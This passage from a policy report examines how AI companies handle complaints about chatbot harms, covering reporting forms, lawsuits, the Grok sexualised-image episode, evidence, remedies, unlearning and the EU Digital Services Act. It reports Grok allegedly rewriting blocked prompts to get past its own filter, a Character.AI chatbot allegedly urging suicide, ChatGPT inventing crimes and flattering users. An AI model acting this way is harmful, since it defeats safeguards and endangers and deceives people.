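| Mistral form | Not a stated requirement | Link | Illegal, harmful or policy-breaking content | Perhaps the action taken; no time frame |
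| Anthropic output form | No; open to the public | Unspecified | Illegal content and policy violations | Nothing promised |
| Google likeness complaint | Yes | Copy; a link is optional | Pictures and videos made with the Gemini app | Confirmation only |

### Harm in a private chat

A person harmed by a web page can send a link to the company that hosts it, and the company can open the page, judge the content and take it down. An AI's answer in a private chat has no public page to link to, and the person it harms may never see it.

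Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about the teacher from the earlier example and reads that he went to prison for theft. She believes it and moves her son to another class without telling the teacher why. She could report the answer in seconds but sees no reason to, and the teacher, who has a strong reason to report it, doesn't know it exists.

If another parent tells the teacher what happened, he still has no link to give Mistral. OpenAI would accept a report without one, but he would have to describe an answer he has only heard about. Anthropic invites reports about content that another user shares publicly or that the reporter receives from Claude. The teacher's case fits neither, though he could still try the form. xAI's procedure for intimate images would not help him, because his complaint is about words.

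He could ask the chatbot about himself and report the result, which might work if the model often invents the conviction. But he may get a different answer, especially if the parent worded her question differently or the chatbot searched the web for her. A harmless answer would not prove that she had misread hers.

The company can investigate without showing him the parent's conversation. Staff could ask the model various questions about him and see whether the accusation comes up, which would be less intrusive than searching users' chats for his name. To make this possible, the form should ask what the chatbot reportedly said, which product gave the answer, roughly when, and how he found out, but it should not require a link.

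He needs the company to correct the model, because deleting the parent's conversation would not protect him if another parent asked. Correcting a model is harder than taking down a page.

### Twenty reports and one response

A user who has the whole conversation may not get an answer either. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, tested OpenAI's reporting form for EU users in September 2025 and published the results in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

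The researchers created an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used a connection that appeared to be in Ireland. They kept the default settings, except that they stopped OpenAI from using the conversations to train its models. On 16 September they had two conversations with ChatGPT, running GPT-5, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. They counted an answer as harmful if it could help someone engage in these behaviours, encouraged them, or made them seem normal.

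The next day they reported the 20 most harmful answers one at a time, choosing "Violence and self-harm" and the relevant subcategory. They then watched the girl's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI responded once, after seven days, without saying which report it was answering, addressing the harmful content or offering any way to take the matter further. A real girl could not have told whether OpenAI had rejected her other 19 reports, was still considering them or had never read them.

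The test covered one company and one account, and 20 reports are too few to estimate how often OpenAI replies. The reports came from two conversations, so OpenAI may have treated them as one complaint and meant its response to cover them all. CCDH, a campaigning group, had an interest in the result and had published a report critical of ChatGPT a month earlier.

The researchers used a pretext to get some of the answers, so OpenAI might reasonably have judged those answers less harmful than CCDH did. This could justify rejecting a report, but it does not explain leaving one unanswered. OpenAI now says on its form that people should expect a confirmation of receipt. If it sends these, anyone who repeated the test would get 20 confirmations but might not get a decision on any of the reports.

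### Reports as notice to the company

A company can learn of a danger from a report even if the sender never gets a useful reply. According to The Indian Express, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, in January 2026 and later filed a version of the lawsuit without the original redactions. In one example, he alleges that a user emailed the company's help centre in March 2025 to report that a chatbot had become aggressive, mocked the user as a mentally ill child and urged suicide.

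BSR's test for whether a company contributed to a harm depends partly on whether the company could have foreseen it. Before this email, Character.AI might have argued that it did not expect a chatbot to become hostile to a user in this way. If the email is genuine, that argument is much weaker for any harm that happened afterwards. The company could have checked whether other users were getting similar messages, even if this user had asked for nothing.

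These are allegations, and one email cannot show how common such messages were. The circumstances of the chats Kentucky cites are also unclear. Character.AI has said it prioritises its users' safety.

In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman in San Francisco alleges that OpenAI failed to act on a warning from someone outside the conversation. Her former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports, some of which scored her honesty and integrity, and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. She had no access to his chats, but she had documents they had produced.

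On 13 November 2025, she emailed OpenAI's safety and support addresses. She gave the man's name and email address, described what he was doing, and asked for a permanent ban. Support replied the next day, called her report "extremely serious and troubling", and said the company was reviewing it. According to the complaint, OpenAI never contacted her again. Over the following weeks, the man threatened her life, and in January police arrested him.

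By her account, OpenAI had already banned him once, in August 2025, for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal the same day, then restored his account the next day with an apology. By contrast, the woman he was harassing got one reply to her report and no decision. OpenAI may have had to protect his privacy, but it could have told her when it finished its review.

A woman asked OpenAI to ban an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account five months before she sued. A judge later decided that the account should stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

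Making reporting difficult would be a bad policy for a company, even if its lawyers worry that every report it receives could become evidence against it. The harm would continue, and the company would lose its chance to stop it early.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results. X and xAI, which developed Grok, were both Elon Musk's companies. His company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October.

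CCDH estimated that Grok posted about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued* explains the method. Researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4,621,335 posts with images on Grok's account. In the sample, 101 of the sexualised images appeared to show children, so the estimate for the whole period was

101 / 20,000 × 4,621,335 ≈ 23,338.

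Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error alone gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19,000 to 28,000. The study also could not establish whether the people pictured had consented, whether the original photographs were already sexualised, or whether the images were illegal. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes at least 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, which is a stronger claim than the study can support.

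AI Forensics, a research group, analysed 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week beginning 25 December. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, more than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of these appeared to show women. The two studies counted different things, but both suggest that making such images was a very common use of Grok at the time.

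Images on X had web addresses, so someone who found a picture of herself could identify it in a complaint. But some images remained available at separate addresses after the original posts were removed, so a victim could easily have believed that her picture was gone when it was not. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images in CCDH's sample were still public.

Users could also make images in Grok's own app or on its website, where the person pictured would not see them unless somebody passed them on. The page where xAI promises removal within 48 hours dates from May 2026, so it doesn't show what victims could expect in January.

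xAI responded in January by limiting image generation and editing to subscribers. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*, it then announced that it had blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothing where these were illegal. Virginia alleges that users could still make such images in Grok's app and on its website. In February the news agency Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users explicitly told it that the people in them had not consented.

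X's safety team blames users who deliberately broke its terms and worked around its safeguards. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that xAI sued one of them in July. A person who sets out to make such pictures deserves much of the blame. But Virginia's investigators report that when they asked Grok about a blocked request, it identified the words that had triggered the filter, wrote a replacement prompt and carried it out. If that is right, the company cannot claim that users defeated its safeguards without help.

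Governments acted quickly but have been slower to reach decisions. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). One question was whether X took down illegal content swiftly once it knew about it. Ofcom can order a company to remedy harm and can fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

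In October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's handling of illegal content and its systems for reporting and complaints, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). X has begun sending Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content (Ofcom, 2026). Similar figures on intimate images would show how long victims wait after reporting them.

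The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok.

On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued the companies over the Grok images, alleging violations of consumer protection laws and seeking penalties and court orders. *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*, a Tom's Guide article citing Reuters, describes these as the first lawsuits by US states over the images.

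British MP Jess Asato has brought a case over sexualised images of her. The company denies liability and argues that obviously fictitious AI material cannot breach a person's right to privacy. That argument is hard to reconcile with the company's own reporting page, which lets people report AI-generated intimate images on the ground that they did not consent. A victim can therefore ask for removal without first proving a breach of privacy.

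### The Take It Down Act and chatbots

Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required certain online services to remove intimate images shared without consent, including images made or altered with AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. In a warning letter, the FTC (2026) explains that a service must remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. A service that fails to do so risks a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

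The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* also recommends that companies give people without an account an easy way to request an image's removal, and assign each request an identifying number. Companies should then tell the person when they have removed the image, or explain why they have not. If a service ignores a request, the person who made it can complain on an FTC website, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog.

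It is unclear how far the Act applies to chatbots. It covers services open to the public that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content, or that publish, host or make available non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of business. X clearly fits the first description. Apps built to undress people in photographs probably fit the second, and the FTC has warned such services that it has reason to believe the Act covers them.

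A general chatbot fits neither description as easily. In a private conversation, the company shows a picture to only one user, which does not much resemble a forum. The company could also argue that the model, not the user, generated the picture, though the user asked for it and may have supplied the original photograph.

Many chatbots also let users publish conversations or pictures, and this feature looks more like a forum. According to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, the Act appears to apply to individual services instead of whole companies, but it is unclear how broadly the FTC will interpret "service". If a picture gallery counts as a separate service, the Act probably covers it. If the gallery is only a small part of a chatbot, the company could argue that the chatbot is not primarily a forum and that the Act covers none of it.

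Guidance from two law firms also leaves it unclear which companies the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers. Finnegan notes that the Act exempts email and internet providers but that the FTC has not clarified how far its coverage extends. Traverse Legal's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained* advises that coverage depends mainly on what a platform allows users to do. xAI's procedure has the same 48-hour deadline as the Act and extends to images in conversations, so the company has promised to act even where the law may not require it.

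Even if a service fully complies, the victim's problem may not be solved. If a user enters the same prompt again, the model will probably make a slightly different picture. Because it isn't an identical copy, she would have to find it and make another request. The Act also covers only images, so it does not help the teacher or the woman in the fake psychological reports.

### Whether people can find these channels and know what to expect

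OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic do reasonably well on the UN's accessibility criterion, at least on the narrow question of whether an outsider may report. Google's likeness complaint excludes anyone who is under 18, has no personal account or lives where the selfie check is unavailable. A 16-year-old whose classmates have made a sexual picture of her would have to use Google's general reporting tools.

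Language is another barrier. A pensioner in Porto who doesn't read English well may need help to write a report to OpenAI, and even to understand the reply. OpenAI's product can converse in Portuguese, so the company could probably also reply to reports in Portuguese, with a person checking the serious cases.

Before a victim can use any of these forms, she has to know which company's model produced the output that harmed her. Someone who receives a fake picture of herself in a group chat usually doesn't know. She may have to try one company after another, sending each a copy of a picture she wants nobody to see. She could at least learn early from Google's automatic check that she has the wrong company.

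A shared reporting service would be better than separate reports to each developer. Someone harmed by an AI-generated picture could send it once, and each developer could check whether its own model had made it. StopNCII, to which Google refers victims of intimate image abuse, already supports similar cooperation. It lets companies share digital fingerprints of reported images so that other platforms can block copies. A shared service would be harder to build for false statements, because text rarely contains any trace of the model that wrote it.

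Companies differ even more in how predictable their responses are. A victim who reports an intimate image to xAI should get a result within 48 hours and be told the outcome. OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic give no deadline for a decision, and Google tells people not to expect updates. The companies could publish a target for each type of complaint, as Anthropic does for two levels of access to its cybersecurity programme. They can't promise everyone the same deadline, because a threat to someone's life is more urgent than an offensive joke, and a false biography may take longer to check than a picture.

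Companies should also give each report a number, as the FTC recommends for reports of intimate images. CCDH, which posed as a girl in its test and sent OpenAI 20 reports, could then have told which ones OpenAI had answered. A person who receives a death threat after making a report, as the woman in San Francisco did, could quote the number and ask for an urgent review. Someone at the company would have to read that request, and the company should tell people in advance how quickly that will happen.

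## Reasons, evidence and remedy owed to a complainant

A person who complains about an AI output may have a screenshot, or only somebody's memory of what it said. The company running the model can usually look up the conversation, the instructions behind it, the version of the model and the score that led a filter to block a request. To meet the UN's criterion that grievance mechanisms be equitable, the company has to share enough of this for the complainant to argue her case. If she wins, the remedy may be hard to deliver, because nobody can delete a single false sentence from a model.

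### Evidence that only the company has

A user whose request is refused sees an apology, while the company can see whether the model or a separate filter refused it, and under which rule.

Complainants also struggle to reproduce what happened, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it tells 2 per cent of the people who ask about the teacher from the earlier example that he went to prison for theft. If he asks about himself 20 times, the chance that he never sees the accusation is

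0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

The complainant would have to ask 149 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the answer again at least once. The company can run these tests for him on the version of the model that gave the answer. It should not reject his complaint because he can't reproduce the answer, or because its own staff failed to reproduce it in two tries.

The same arithmetic applies to testing a repair. If 300 test questions produce no accusation, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent for questions of that kind. At a rate of 1 per cent, there would still be a 40 per cent chance that at least one of 50 parents who asked about him would read that he is a thief.

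According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that when a user closes an account or turns off chat history, it deletes the conversations within 30 days, with a few exceptions for fraud, legal and similar purposes. Deletion protects users, but it could destroy the only record of what ChatGPT said about somebody else. A company that receives a credible complaint should therefore keep a copy of the relevant exchange until the case is over.

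Even the company cannot find some evidence. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a case in which someone asked OpenAI in June 2023 for all the personal data about them that it had used to train its models. Sixteen months later, after the regulator had intervened, OpenAI sent a copy of the personal data it held. It explained that its training data has no index of people. It could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but this would miss other mentions of the person. Its search for this complainant's identifier found nothing. The regulator invited the complainant to object, received no objection and treated the matter as settled.

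OpenAI often cannot explain why a model wrote a particular sentence. Canadian investigators noted that its chief executive had called ChatGPT a "black box". A complainant can still expect the company to explain what happened and which rule it applied.

### What a fair procedure would disclose

A fair reply to the teacher would tell him:

- which product and version of the model gave the answer, and whether it had searched the web;
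- whether staff found the conversation or reproduced the accusation, and in how many attempts;
- which rule they applied, and why they accepted or rejected his complaint;
- what they changed and how they tested the change;
- how he can challenge the decision.

The complainant should see the findings in draft, because he can catch mistakes that the staff cannot. For example, the staff might have tested questions about another man with the same name.

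The parent who asked about the teacher has done nothing wrong and is entitled to privacy. The company can confirm what the chatbot said about him without showing him her question, which may mention her son. Even a summary could identify her if few people would have asked that question. OHCHR advises that a grievance mechanism should disclose personal information only with explicit, informed consent, so the company could ask for hers. If she declines, someone independent could read the exchange and tell the teacher whether the company's summary is fair.

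According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI already pays outside workers to read users' private chats, so it could hardly object that nobody may read them. Helping someone a chat may have harmed seems at least as good a reason to read it, provided that users know this can happen.

The balance changes when the user may be a harasser, like the man who allegedly used ChatGPT to write fake psychological reports about his former girlfriend. The victim has a much stronger claim to know what he made and whether he is still making it. But the company could be wrong about him, and giving his details to an angry complainant could put him in danger. The company can preserve the evidence, tell her whether it has acted, and let a court decide whether to disclose his identity.

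As with appeals, a company can explain a refusal without disclosing the filter's score. It could tell a user that the filter wrongly flagged her log file as malware, that the rules allow her to analyse it, and that the company has lifted the block. If she disputes that account, an independent reviewer can check the score. Rules on subjects such as sexual fiction or legal advice rarely need to be secret.

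In May 2026 OpenAI promised to make the data it exports to users easier to understand within six months, and to explain better how they can challenge the data's accuracy or completeness, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*. This helps people who want to see their own data more than people harmed by someone else's chat.

The amount of proof a company requires should depend on the remedy. For a correction, the teacher should only have to show that the accusation is false, not that the model made it, because blocking an accusation the model never made harms no one. A man with a real conviction might request the same correction to hide it, so the company should check court records or press reports first. For compensation, the company can reasonably ask for evidence that somebody saw the answer and that it harmed the teacher. If the company has deleted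 the conversation, it should not hold the missing record against him.

### Technical fixes and their limits

**Removing a hosted copy** is the simplest fix if the parent published her conversation, but it leaves the model unchanged.

**Correcting a retrieved source** helps when a chatbot has searched the web and repeated a mistake it found there. Someone can correct the page, or the company can tell the chatbot to ignore it. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, OpenAI can also respond to a correction request by nudging ChatGPT to search the web whenever a user asks about that person. OpenAI claims this effectively deals with the risk of inaccurate answers. That is plausible for a politician with a long public record, but a search for the teacher might find nothing, or find a thief who shares his name.

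**Filtering outputs** stops an answer before the user sees it. OpenAI can put a person's verified details, such as a name, on a blocklist and check both questions and answers against it. For public figures, it can now block a single false detail without blocking the rest. Filtering does not change the model, and a misspelt name or a description such as "the chemistry teacher on Mill Lane" may get past the filter.

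Changing the instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation takes minutes. A line telling the model not to accuse private individuals of crimes without a source could protect many people at once. But the model may not always follow it, and companies that build products on the model write their own instructions. Adding a separate line for every complainant would soon become unmanageable.

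**Further training**, or fine-tuning, uses examples of good answers to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Any improvement applies to every product that uses the updated model. But training a model to answer "Who is he?" correctly may not fix its answer to "Is he safe around children?" The Canadian investigators accepted that it may be "difficult, or almost impossible" to guarantee that a false statement never returns, because ChatGPT generates answers from statistical links between words and has no database entry to correct.

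**Machine unlearning** is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. OpenAI told the investigators that reversing training in this way is "not currently feasible". Each adjustment to the weights builds on all the earlier ones, so the influence of one web page spreads through the whole model.

Approximate methods exist, but tests of them have been discouraging. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that, with methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models still retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Compressing the models by storing each weight less precisely, a common way to make them cheaper to run, raised this to 83 per cent. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and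 Roger, 2024) reports that retraining models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten brought back other forgotten facts too, and the models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy.

These methods seem to hide facts more than erase them. That may be good enough for a chatbot, since ordinary users cannot retrain or compress the model behind it, but the company should repeat its tests whenever it retrains or compresses the model itself. Hiding facts is much less useful for an open model, which users can retrain or compress.

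Unlearning is also a poor remedy for an invented accusation. If no document linked the teacher to a theft, the company has no document whose influence it could remove. Removing his school and subject from the model would leave it with fewer facts about him and might make it more likely to guess.

**Retraining** a model from scratch on cleaner data is the most thorough option but far too expensive to do for one person, so complainants have to wait for the next model. OpenAI promises to filter a successful complainant's verified details out of future training, and it now masks much of the private information in its training data. The teacher would need a filter or a new instruction in the meantime, then a test each time the company releases a new version, because a new model can still invent things.

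Some people get none of these fixes. OpenAI will not correct or block information unless it can verify that the information relates to the person asking, which may be impossible for someone with a common name. It may also refuse deletion to people it considers public figures, generally those with a Wikipedia page. OpenAI gave the investigators no figures on how many requesters it identifies. If ChatGPT calls someone named John Smith a thief, he may be harmed as badly as anyone else, and a general rule against unsourced accusations would help him without OpenAI having to identify him.

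### Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), the story was false but contained real details. Holmen has three sons and comes from Trondheim, and ChatGPT came close to the real age gap between two of the boys.

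He complained to OpenAI and received what noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, calls a "template-answer". On 20 March 2025 noyb took his case to Norway's data protection authority. Its complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct mistakes without delay.

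OpenAI warns users that answers may be wrong. noyb lawyer Joakim Söderberg replied that a company cannot spread false information and then add a small disclaimer, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children*. Holmen said he was most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it.

OpenAI has a better argument based on the word "reasonable", since a company that could not reliably prevent every fabrication might still have done all it reasonably could. How strong that argument is depends on the kind of error. OpenAI told the Canadian investigators that it had never assessed the general accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's output about people, but that it had tested for false criminal claims, so it evidently knew about this danger and thought it could do something about it.

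By the time noyb filed the complaint, OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT. TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reported that noyb acknowledged ChatGPT no longer identified Holmen as a murderer, but maintained that the false information remained in the system. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reported that OpenAI said the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT.

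The update probably removed most of the practical danger to Holmen, but it was a general product improvement, so nobody had to decide whether his complaint was justified or explain the answer to him. It is also unclear what it would mean for the accusation to "remain", because a model's weights do not store sentences as separate records. OpenAI could test whether ChatGPT still makes the accusation when search is off, and give him the results.

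He has asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output, fine-tune the model so that it is accurate about him, and restrict its use of his data during the investigation. He also wants OpenAI to notify everyone who received the output, and noyb has suggested a fine. Fine-tuning might not work reliably, for the reasons above. An order to stop ChatGPT from making the accusation, with regular tests to check compliance, would give him most of what he needs and let OpenAI choose the method.

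The case was still pending in late November 2026, 20 months after noyb filed it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken over as lead authority by June 2025, the date of the last entry in noyb's record of the case. Noyb's April 2024 complaint about a public figure's wrong date of birth is also undecided. In that case, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts.

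### The names ChatGPT would not say

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to produce the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and soon restored the name. Users found several other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley.

Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, but he later dropped the legal claim. Turley, an American law professor, had publicly objected to a false accusation of sexual harassment. OpenAI did not explain every block, but these two were most likely a blunt attempt to prevent more false accusations.

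Blocking a name solves one person's problem but creates problems for others who share the name or need to mention it. Another Brian Hood could not get help with his CV unless he left his name off. A teacher with a Jonathan Turley in her class could not ask ChatGPT to tidy up the register, and a student could not get a summary of an article that quoted Professor Turley. Someone who did not want ChatGPT to summarise a web page could hide one of the blocked names in it. The affected users would see an unexplained error and not know that a stranger's complaint had caused it.

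Blocking a person's name also disadvantages that person. Hood's constituents could not ask ChatGPT what he had done as mayor, or learn from it that the bribery story was false. OpenAI could have followed OHCHR's advice on consultation by asking Hood whether he would rather have ChatGPT block his name or correct the false claim.

Blocking a name entirely can still be right for a few days, when the accusation is grave and the company has no narrower fix ready. The block should have an end date, and the error message should mention that the name is restricted and offer a way to object. When the block ends, the company should allow the name and block only the false claim. OpenAI's newer ability to block single details is a clear improvement, although OpenAI developed it for public figures and most people with a common name are not famous.

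### Matching the remedy to the harm

Correcting a model protects people in future but does not make up for what has already happened. A complainant may need several kinds of remedy, and developers publicly offer only a few of them:

| Harm | Remedy that would fit | What developers publicly offer |
|---|---|---|
| A false accusation | Correction, apology, a letter he can show to others, money for lost work | OpenAI accepts correction requests and may block the name |
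| A sexual image made without consent | Removal, a block on making more, money for counselling | xAI promises removal within 48 hours; Google may restrict the maker's account |
| Dangerous advice | Explanation, compensation, a warning to others who got the same advice | Ways to report it, with no promised remedy for the person |
| A wrongful ban | Restored access, apology, refund for the lost days | OpenAI reverses the ban if an appeal succeeds |
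| A mistaken refusal | A prompt second look, the answer, sometimes a refund | Anthropic reviews reported blocks for approved cybersecurity users |
| An unjustified refusal rule | A new rule, and notice to the people it affected | No formal way to ask; Anthropic has loosened its biology filter without one |

**Correction** should reach the people who read the falsehood as well as future users. Software could find the conversations in which the chatbot accused the teacher and post a notice in each, without any employee reading them. He should decide whether to have this done, since a notice could remind people of something they had forgotten or never believed. A letter from the company confirming that its product invented the story might help him more when he next applies for a job.

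**An apology** does a company little harm if it is specific. A template like the one Holmen received may make things worse, because it suggests that nobody read the complaint. Companies fear that an apology will look like an admission of liability. OpenAI's apologies so far have mostly concerned public tragedies and account errors. OpenAI could at least tell Holmen that the story was false and that ChatGPT made it up, since nobody disputes either fact.

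**Compensation** is the largest gap. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Google do not promise any in their complaint procedures, so people who want money generally have to negotiate privately or go to court. A company could begin by paying for documented losses up to a modest limit. A teacher who can show that he lost £3,000 of private tuition income because a model invented a criminal conviction for him could then claim up to that limit and keep his right to sue for the rest. Developers could object that with hundreds of millions of users, even a small payment for each mistake would be ruinous and would attract fraud. This is a good argument against paying for every wrong answer, but not against paying for documented losses.

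**Restored access and refunds** suit people who lost a service they had paid for. If a wrongful ban lasts ten days, the user should get the account back with its past work intact, along with a refund for those ten days. A refund is a poor remedy for the engineer whose servers went undefended during an attack, because he lost much more than the subscription fee. It does nothing for someone on a free plan, who may have needed the answer just as badly.

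The most useful remedy for a wrongful refusal is often the answer itself, if it comes in time. If a faulty rule caused the refusal, the company should also change the rule for everyone. It should first check whom the rule protects, since loosening a filter on questions about phone tracking might help a stalker as well as a frightened wife.

### Learning from complaints

A complaint can improve later models only if somebody turns it into a test. If the teacher's complaint turned out to be justified, staff would record the product, model version, language and type of error, then look for other complaints with the same cause. They would write questions that bring out the fault, including questions about other people in ordinary jobs, and run them before and after the repair. The company would keep these questions and run them on every new model, because a fault that disappeared in one version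 can return in the next. OpenAI's reply that Holmen's case concerned an earlier version would be far more convincing if it included such test results.

The company should also test whether the repair has caused new harm. A model repaired to stop false accusations might refuse to discuss anybody by name. The tests would therefore need to include questions the model should answer, such as what a mayor has said about a new road, as well as questions it should handle with caution. OHCHR also advises grievance mechanisms to evaluate whether their remedies worked and to ask complainants about their experience. A company could ask the teacher six months later whether anyone has confronted him about the theft again.

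The number of complaints is a poor guide to how common each fault is, because some people are much more likely to complain than others. Suppose a chatbot wrongly refuses 1 per cent of 100,000 harmless questions in English and 10 per cent of 2,000 in Zulu. That makes 1,000 wrongful refusals in English and 200 in Zulu. If 5 per cent of those in English lead to a complaint but only 0.5 per cent of those in Zulu do, because the complaint form is in English, the company receives 50 complaints from English speakers and one from a Zulu speaker. It might conclude that the problem is mainly in English, although a harmless question in Zulu is ten times as likely to be refused.

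Famous or determined people also complain more effectively than others. OpenAI's testing shows both the value of complaints and their limits. It tested its models for false criminal accusations after such cases had made the news, but it had not checked how often they got an ordinary person's job, marriage or health wrong. The random samples of conversations described earlier for refusals would help here too, as would asking organisations that work with people who rarely complain.

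A high number of complaints can also be misleading. A government or a large company could organise thousands of complaints about truthful criticism, hoping the developer will train its model to avoid the subject. Staff should therefore judge complaints on their merits and treat the number only as a reason to look into them.

Training a model directly to reduce complaints is even riskier. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

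Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT reassured her as she stopped taking her epilepsy medicine. A user in that position might rate the reassuring answers highly and give a thumbs-down to any that told her to see a doctor. Training on those ratings would then make the model give more of the answers that were harming the user.

Training a model to reduce complaints could also produce more silent refusals, because users rarely report refusals they have not noticed. Third parties would also be worse off, because they give no ratings, and a user who asks for a cruel joke about a classmate will be satisfied with receiving one.

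It is safer for people to decide each complaint under a written standard and for the company to train the model on those decisions. The company can then measure its progress by how often independent reviewers find faults in random samples. A fall in complaints would count as progress only if reviewers also found fewer faults.

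## Who reviews the company's decision, and what is published

When someone complains about a chatbot, the company that runs it usually decides the complaint. If the company rejects it, the person may be able to go to court or a regulator, but the company's own procedure rarely lets anyone else review the decision. The UN's legitimacy criterion requires a procedure that people can trust, which is hard to achieve when the company accused of the harm also decides the complaint.

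### The case against companies judging themselves

A company that upholds a complaint may have to pay compensation, admit a fault that other victims can cite in court, or tell its staff that they wrote a bad rule. It avoids this by rejecting the complaint, and the complainant rarely sees enough evidence to prove the decision wrong. For example, the woman in San Francisco who reported her alleged stalker could ask only a court, outside OpenAI, to review the company's alleged decision to restore his account.

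Companies have some reasons to be fair. A user who gets her account back may keep paying for it, and a complaint can reveal a fault that is harming thousands of other people. The conflict of interest is worst when the company might owe a lot of money, or when the complaint challenges a rule it wants to keep.

OHCHR suggests several safeguards, including a separate budget and staff for handling complaints. At an AI developer, these staff could report to the board of directors instead of the managers responsible for the model. The board could fix their budget a year ahead, so that nobody could cut it after an awkward decision. The staff would still be employees, though, and those who own company shares could lose money if a decision caused a scandal.

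Conflict-of-interest rules would deal with part of this problem. They should bar people from reviewing refusals under rules they wrote and from judging complaints about models they helped train. A small developer may struggle to find reviewers who meet both conditions.

OHCHR also suggests an advisory panel. A developer's panel could include doctors, lawyers, former complainants and organisations that help victims of image abuse. Every few months, it could read a sample of closed cases and publish its opinion of them. The panel cannot change outcomes, and the company probably chooses its members, so it will have little influence if the company can keep the panel's opinions private.

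The strongest safeguard is referral to an outside body, because someone other than the company then judges the dispute. A developer may reasonably worry about showing outsiders its users' conversations, or details of the filter that stops people from designing pathogens, but vetted reviewers could handle those cases.

### Four steps in the Digital Services Act

The EU already requires social media companies to deal with outside reviewers. Its Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), gives people four ways to challenge what a company does about online content:

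| Step | What it provides | Services bound |
|---|---|---|
| Notice (Article 16) | Anyone can report content they consider illegal and must get a decision | Hosting services, including online platforms |
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | A user learns why the company restricted her content or account | Hosting services, including online platforms |
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | The company reconsiders its decision, free of charge | Online platforms, except very small companies |
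| Out-of-court settlement (Article 21) | A certified outside body reviews the decision | Online platforms, except very small companies |

A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes this information available to the public. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) explains that sending a private message does not count as making information public, because the sender decides who receives it. A company that only stores people's files must therefore accept notices and give reasons, but it need not provide an internal appeal or deal with an outside body.

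A notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, such as a web address, and confirm that the sender believes the report is accurate. It should also include the sender's name and email address, except in cases of child sexual abuse. Mistral requests almost exactly this information on its form. The company must confirm receipt and announce its decision "without undue delay", but the Act does not specify a number of days.

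A statement of reasons must give the facts behind the decision, the law or rule the user broke, any use of automated tools, and the ways to challenge it.

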